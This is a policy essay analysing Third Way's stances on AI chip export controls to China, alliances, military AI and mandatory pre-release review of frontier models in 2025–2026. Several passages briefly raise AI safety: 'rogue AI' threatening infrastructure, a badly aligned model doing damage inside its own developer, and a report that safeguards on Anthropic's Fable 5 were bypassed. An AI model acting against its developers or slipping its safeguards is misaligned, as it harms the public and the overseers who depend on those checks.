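By the reasoning in its February post, Third Way should have objected to the sale of the H20, a chip whose main strength was inference. If inference decides who keeps the lead, chips do too, because inference runs on them. A Chinese company that has copied an American model still needs chips to offer it to millions of users.

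However, the post was too pessimistic about restricting models. It is right about models with public weights, but in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum. Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, a government can keep the most advanced abilities from most foreign users for a while, but not those that were at the frontier a few months earlier.

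"Slow but not stop" is also compatible with wanting controls, if the delay is worthwhile. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) says the controls were always meant as a "speed bump" and never as a wall. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long it lasts, what the United States does with the time and what the lost sales cost. Third Way answers none of these questions. The government hasn't done much better. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the desired end state of the controls as unresolved.

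The May memo is harder to reconcile with Third Way's support for open models. Guha and Sagatelova don't want China to get American "AI capabilities" as part of a deal. Yet Third Way's 2025 paper on open models would have American companies publish capable models that anyone in China could download for free, and Sexton's agenda opposes legal limits on open-source AI. Read literally, the memo objects only to trading capabilities away, so the positions don't contradict each other outright. But there is little point in keeping capabilities out of a deal if China can get them from free models.

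Third Way could reply that an open American model gains users worldwide, which may justify letting China have it too, whereas an H200 sold to China mainly adds to Chinese computing power. That position seems reasonable to test against the evidence on Chinese open models, but none of these papers states it.

A change of authors may also explain the change in emphasis. Sexton writes about AI. Guha leads Third Way's new Foreign Policy Project and previously worked in the State Department's Office of Sanctions Coordination, according to Third Way's *Sumona Guha*. She was also writing after the H200 decision, which made chip sales much more consequential.

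### Allies

Guha and Sagatelova put allies first among their four priorities. They want the United States to talk to its European and Asian allies before and after a summit with Xi, so that a deal doesn't surprise them. They also want it to bring together the leaders of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and repair its relations with India. Allies could then put coordinated pressure on China over technology transfer, supply chains and military deterrence. A participant in one of Third Way's focus groups made the same point, saying of going to a bar fight, "I'd want to have my friends with me."

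India had good reason to be unhappy after the United States imposed a 50% tariff on it in 2025. CNAS (2025) described relations as at their lowest point in decades. Guha was the senior director for South Asia on the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022.

The Quad isn't the most important group for chip controls, though, because it includes Japan but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines needed to print the finest patterns onto silicon. Japanese companies supply many of the other machines and materials, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If only the United States bans its companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China, China can buy much of what it needs from Dutch and Japanese companies, and American companies lose the sales for little benefit. Washington has therefore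 worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments since 2022 to restrict this equipment, as the American Action Forum notes.

Chipmaking equipment may matter more than chips in the long run. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) points out that chips wear out or become obsolete and need replacing every few years, so even a successful smuggler gains only a temporary advantage. A country that can make its own chips can keep replacing them. Guha and Sagatelova don't mention the equipment, even though it is probably the best example of why stronger controls need allies.

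Controls also depend on countries that host data centers, where Third Way's aims start to conflict. Shen expected American and Chinese companies to compete for markets including Southeast Asia and Latin America, and Sexton wanted an aggressive export strategy. The November rule requires licenses for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. This makes it harder for China to rent chips there, but also harder for local companies to buy American ones. The government tried to reduce the conflict by exempting companies headquartered in the United States, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. American cloud companies may therefore benefit from the rule, while a Malaysian competitor has more reason to consider buying from Huawei.

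Third Way also wants allies to treat American technology companies fairly. Sexton asks the government to protect American interests from "international overreach", and Whittaker wants Democrats to use every diplomatic tool against foreign taxes and rules that unfairly target these companies. One of her main examples is the European Union, whose help matters for controls on chipmaking equipment. She says that not every foreign regulation calls for a forceful response and that pressure should serve broader strategic aims. But neither she nor Guha and Sagatelova say whether export controls or the defense of American companies should take priority if, for instance, Washington asked the Dutch government to restrict ASML further while threatening Europe over its digital rules.

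### Defense

Third Way's advice on defense is thin. Sexton devotes one item to weapons, the last on a list that also includes robots for park maintenance. He asks the government to buy new weapons that use AI and counter new technological threats from states and other groups. He doesn't say what kinds of weapons, how many or at what cost.

Guha and Sagatelova add that China "outmatches" the United States on drones and other fighting capabilities, and that the war with Iran has depleted American military resources. They call rebuilding these defenses essential. They give no figures for either country's drones, and don't say whether the problem is the number of drones, their price or the software that flies them, each of which would need a different remedy.

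The advice on cybersecurity is a little more specific. Sexton wants to reverse the Trump administration's job cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and infrastructure such as power and water systems. He would also give more money to CISA, the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and have them work together against "rogue AI" that threatens infrastructure. Ten months later Guha and Sagatelova were still complaining about staff cuts and missing leaders at CISA and the FBI.

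Cybersecurity also matters for the chip controls, because a Chinese spy who steals the parameters of a leading American model gets the result of an enormous amount of computing without needing the chips. Rebuilding CISA would help only indirectly, since the parameters belong to private companies. Sexton's proposal that government and companies work together to protect AI models from foreign espionage would address the theft more directly, but he gives it only half a line.

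Third Way does not appear to have published a fuller paper on military AI, or any position on how much control humans should keep over weapons. That is a serious gap, because the Pentagon wants to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and other machines to compete with China. According to SecurityWeek, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, came to see Anthropic's ethical restrictions on the use of its Claude model as an irrational obstacle to this effort. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported that Trump ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's guardrails on military AI in June 2026.

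China's military is moving in the same direction. Its strategists expect AI to make autonomous operations possible and to speed up the choice of targets, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Third Way's advice would lead a Democrat to vote for more drones and AI-enabled weapons, but it doesn't cover whether those weapons should be able to fire without a human decision.

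## How the position compares with others, and whether policymakers adopted it

Sexton wrote his July 2025 agenda mainly to give Democrats a position on regulating AI. He told Jones that many people thought congressional Democrats didn't know what they wanted. Since then, Third Way has changed its position on regulation more than its position on China.

### Doomers, accelerationists and the July 2025 agenda

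Sexton divides the debate into pessimists and accelerationists. The best-known "doomer" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that building superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone. Yudkowsky would shut down the data centers that train AI, including those of governments and militaries, and has suggested airstrikes on rogue ones. Sexton also describes milder pessimists, such as the signatories of a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The accelerationists include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that delaying life-saving AI through regulation "is a form of murder".

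Sexton's alternative is to "advance, protect, and implement". The government would advance AI by speeding up permits for clean energy, setting aside federal land for data centers, funding research, dropping tariffs on components and admitting more skilled immigrants. It would protect people by criminalizing deepfake pornography, letting them contest AI decisions in areas such as lending, and standardizing AI rules at the federal level. It would implement AI by testing AI tutors in public schools, encouraging medical uses and retraining workers.

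Many people belong to neither the camp that wants to halt AI nor the camp that wants to leave it alone. Some, for example, want the government to test powerful models before release, as Sexton himself did by August 2026.

He also takes the doomers more seriously than the label suggests. He calls Yudkowsky's arguments "logically rigorous" and never says where they go wrong. He warns that rogue AI poses security challenges, and he wants agencies and companies to check that models are aligned with human interests. But he objects that slowing AI would be futile, because the technology will advance regardless and China would steer it worse.

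That makes Sexton's central claim surprising. He writes that the greatest risk is failing to enable AI to help people, not failing to regulate it. He doesn't compare the size of the two risks, though the same agenda warns that AI may enable terrorists or hostile states to cause catastrophic harm. Nobody can undo an engineered pandemic, while a school that gets AI tutors two years late can still use them. Andreessen could reply that patients die waiting for new medicines, which is a good reason to speed up medical research but hardly applies to most of Sexton's list.

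His evidence that regulation does harm is weak too. He says the European Union's AI Act has stifled AI there, citing Meta's decision not to release one of its Llama models in Europe. That decision denied Europeans an American product, but it does little to explain why Europe has few leading developers of its own.

### The turn toward regulation in 2026

Third Way feared in February 2025 that support for guardrails would fade, and it raised that concern again in 2026. In its March *Statement on the White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ruth Whittaker, Third Way's director of technology policy, criticized the framework for lacking enforceable standards. She went further on June 2, saying in response to Trump's executive order on AI security that Washington should have the power to limit a model's release if its dangers are too great (Third Way, 2026). She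 wanted Congress to write the rules because presidents had added and removed guardrails several times since 2023.

Ten days later the government did restrict a model. According to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, another company found a way to bypass the safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5 and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government then issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

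Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, and asks whether OpenAI would have received the same treatment or whether the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The question is fair, but his source for the similarity compares the two models as coding tools, which doesn't show that they were equally dangerous.

His remedy, published on August 20, 2026, is a mandatory review of every frontier model before its public release. A model that fails could not go on sale. He suggests two possible reviewers:

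- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Sexton thinks its $15 million budget is far too small and wants at least $100 million a year. He worries that a government agency could be slow, and that the White House could interfere.
- Independent Verification Organizations would be private auditors with a government license. They might be harder for a president to control, but the AI companies would pay them, so they could become rubber stamps. They would also have more trouble getting classified information.

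Sexton says the goal is not to slow AI development. That is partly consistent with his agenda, since a company can keep training its next model while reviewers examine the last one. But in 2025 he opposed licensing regimes that would entrench established companies, and requiring every frontier model to pass a review before release is very close to licensing. He wants the process to be light enough not to deter competitors, but he doesn't explain how a small company would afford it.

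Open-weight models are a bigger problem for Sexton's 2026 proposal. His agenda opposed legal limits on them, but the proposal covers any lab that releases a frontier model in the United States and makes no exception for them. He wants decisions to be reversible where possible, but a regulator that reverses an approval can't recall weights people have already downloaded. A Chinese company could also publish its weights abroad while an equally capable American model waited for approval. Third Way wants American models to win users around the world, so this would be a serious drawback by its own standards, and Sexton doesn't discuss it.

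The new proposal would do more than the 2025 agenda to prevent a catastrophe, but it addresses fewer kinds. Sexton now writes about AI "in the wrong hands", such as those of someone making a bioweapon or attacking computer systems, and no longer about rogue AI. His mandatory review would mainly assess whether a model is safe to release, but a badly aligned model could do damage inside the company that built it before anyone applied to release it. Sexton does want evaluations throughout development, and the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills he discusses, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model during that stage.

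### Hawks, sellers and safety advocates

On chip sales, Third Way has moved closer to China hawks than to advocates of freer trade. Its position on slowing AI is harder to classify, because the group now accepts that the government should keep some American models off the market.

| Position | Advanced AI chips for China | Slowing American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Third Way in 2026 | Strengthen controls | No, but block unsafe releases |
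| China hawks, such as Feith | Tighten controls much further | No, slow China instead |
| Advocates of freer sales, such as ITIF | Sell less advanced chips | No |
| Safety-focused writers | Many favor controls | Yes, if needed to prevent a catastrophe |

Hawks and advocates of freer chip sales both want the United States to lead, but they disagree about what China would do with American chips. Advocates argue that sales pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Hawks reply that China will buy only until it can make its own. Beijing's reluctance to let companies import the H200 in early 2026 supports the hawks on this point, since it suggests that China is trying to avoid dependence. It also means that permission to sell doesn't always lead to sales, so both sides may overstate how much a single licensing decision matters.

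Many safety-focused analysts, whom Third Way might call doomers, also favor chip controls, one of Third Way's main China policies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did some of the early research on controlling chips, and Sexton lists it among the think tanks that effective altruists funded or founded. (Effective altruists try to do the most good with charitable money, and many of them worry about AI.) The safety-focused analysts have different reasons from the hawks. They argue that a large American lead would give developers time to stop and fix a dangerous model, and that governments could check whether a rival was keeping an agreement if they knew where the chips were.

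The alliances change on open-weight models, since hawks can object that China gets them for free and safety-focused writers can object that nobody can recall them. But hawks don't all agree. The House Republican chairmen who investigated Chinese models complained that no American company offered an open model as cheap and capable as the Chinese ones, which is close to Third Way's own argument.

The groups also differ on what they hope for or fear from talks with Beijing. Guha and Sagatelova accept summits but don't want Trump to trade away technology at them, and a hawk would agree. Advocates of freer sales have less to fear from a deal that includes chips. Safety-focused writers value talks mainly as a chance to agree on limits to AI itself, which is possible only if China would keep to them.

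### Whether China would fill the gap

Sexton says Washington broadly recognizes that China would "readily fill the void" if the United States slowed down, "as DeepSeek showed". But DeepSeek released its R1 model while American companies were developing AI at full speed. R1 showed that a Chinese company could follow closely and cheaply. Following is easier than leading because a follower can read published research, distill American models and avoid ideas that have already failed. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would have to do more of the original research themselves, with fewer chips.

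They would probably still catch up, because they are only months behind. How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A lead of several months would mostly survive a delay of a few weeks, but the United States would almost certainly lose it by stopping alone for two years.

The people Sexton criticizes did not propose that the United States stop alone. The 2023 letter asked all AI labs to pause, and the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed are a way to stop anyone who continues after others have stopped. Sexton's objection is strong against a unilateral slowdown but doesn't rebut the case for a mutual one.

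To answer it, he would have to show that governments couldn't reach or verify an agreement. He comes closest when he tells lawmakers to assume that AI development is "fundamentally anarchic" at the international level. In international relations, anarchy means only that no authority stands above states. That was also true in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles and checked each other's compliance by satellite.

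AI would be harder to check. Inspectors could look for the large numbers of chips and the electricity needed to train a leading model. But about a million restricted Nvidia chips may have reached China despite the export controls, and inspectors could lose track of as many. More efficient training methods would also let a cheater do more with a small hidden data center. A verified pause is possible in principle, but nobody has yet shown that it would work in practice.

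Other critics say that talk of a race misdescribes the situation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies promote the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Sexton presents Andreessen as one of the two extremes, but his own main argument against slowing AI is much the same as Andreessen's.

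A claim can be true even when a company has an interest in it. China does have capable AI companies, and its government wants to lead. But the criticism is a good reason to ask for better evidence than a Washington consensus that the industry helped create, especially when the claim comes from a think tank that takes money from Google.

Two developments in autumn 2026 bear on the question but don't settle it. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two governments are willing to talk about the dangers of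 AI, which is more than one would expect from Sexton's picture of anarchy, but they have announced no limit on training and no way to verify one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had, on its own, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This shows that a leading developer can choose to wait, but six weeks is too short to test whether waiting would let China take the lead. The delay could even help the United States stay ahead if it makes Anthropic's models harder for spies to steal.

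### Evidence of influence

Third Way's agreement with a policy is weak evidence that it influenced the policy, because several groups usually want the same thing. Stronger evidence would be that Third Way proposed a measure before others did, that its wording appeared in a law, or that officials credited Third Way.

Third Way made its clearest claim of success in 2022, about an earlier project on catching and prosecuting cybercriminals. Shen and Browder wrote that the Biden administration had taken up the project's ideas and that its infrastructure law and the annual defense bill included them. Their footnote cites three papers, all by Third Way. One is a set of recommendations from November 2020, before Biden took office, so Third Way may well have made some proposals first. The footnote doesn't name any official who credited Third Way or quote a matching passage from either law.

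The claim that Third Way influenced cybercrime policy has some indirect support. Mieke Eoyang, who had led Third Way's National Security Program, became the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy in 2021. Officials can use ideas from a former job without citing them, and congressional staff seldom say which memo gave them an idea, so a lack of public credit doesn't prove that Third Way had no influence. But influence on cybercrime policy wouldn't show that Third Way had also shaped policy on China or AI.

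The Biden administration released its National Security Strategy in October 2022, four months after Third Way launched its China initiative. In a Third Way statement (2022), Shen praised the strategy for warning that China wanted to shape the world's use of technology, and said this was why the initiative called for democratic norms. She did not claim to have influenced the strategy. Biden had been describing the era as a contest between democracies and autocracies since 2021, so Third Way more likely took the theme from him.

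Sexton's agenda and Trump's AI Action Plan came out on the same day, so neither could have been based on the other's published text. Both favored data centers on federal land, open models and exports of American AI, and the technology industry also wanted much of this. In 2026, Sexton borrowed from Trump's plan, citing it when he called for a center where companies and the government could share information about AI threats.

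He told Jones that bipartisan agreement on deepfakes could lead to a series of laws. Two months before the agenda appeared, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

The agenda also overlaps with the views of moderate Democrats in Congress. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* describes a plan by the New Democrat Coalition for a start-up visa, more skilled immigration and more research funding. Representative Sam Liccardo, a member of the coalition, attacked Trump over immigration, tariffs and research, all of which are in Sexton's "advance" pillar. Centrist Democrats and technology companies have long wanted more skilled immigration, so one would expect this overlap even if Liccardo had not read Sexton's work.

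Third Way has an even weaker claim to credit for the chip bills. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. That October, the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators left the act out of the final version. Guha and Sagatelova didn't call for stronger controls until May 2026. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, which their memo doesn't mention.

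Sexton had hoped to give the whole Democratic Party a position, but that has not happened. In January, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to challenge technology billionaires and resist data centers and those who favored an approach friendlier to innovation. Advocacy groups were already complaining that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had close ties to large technology companies. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported that the party still had no vision for AI, although parties rarely write new platforms for midterm elections.

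By November the populists seemed to have more momentum. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028* (2026), described Tomorrow Together, a group that had spent $6.5 million on midterm candidates who wanted more AI regulation. The group had also pushed for limits on data centers. Third Way had advised moderate Democrats not to block data centers, according to E&E News' *Centrist group*. Many Democrats now see an opportunity to become the party of AI guardrails. That fits Third Way's 2026 statements much better than its 2025 agenda, but Third Way may have been following its party or reacting to the same new AI models as everyone else.

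The dates of the current bills on frontier AI suggest that Third Way was again following others. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Third Way called for a bipartisan law only two days before the draft came out, too late to have shaped it. Sexton's detailed proposal came in August and took the idea of private auditors from these bills. He credits the $100 million budget for CAISI to the draft and to the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

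Sexton does object that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it, and he proposes adding that duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. If Congress adds the duty Sexton proposes, Third Way will have a stronger claim to influence on AI policy than it has had so far, particularly if the sponsors credit it with the idea.
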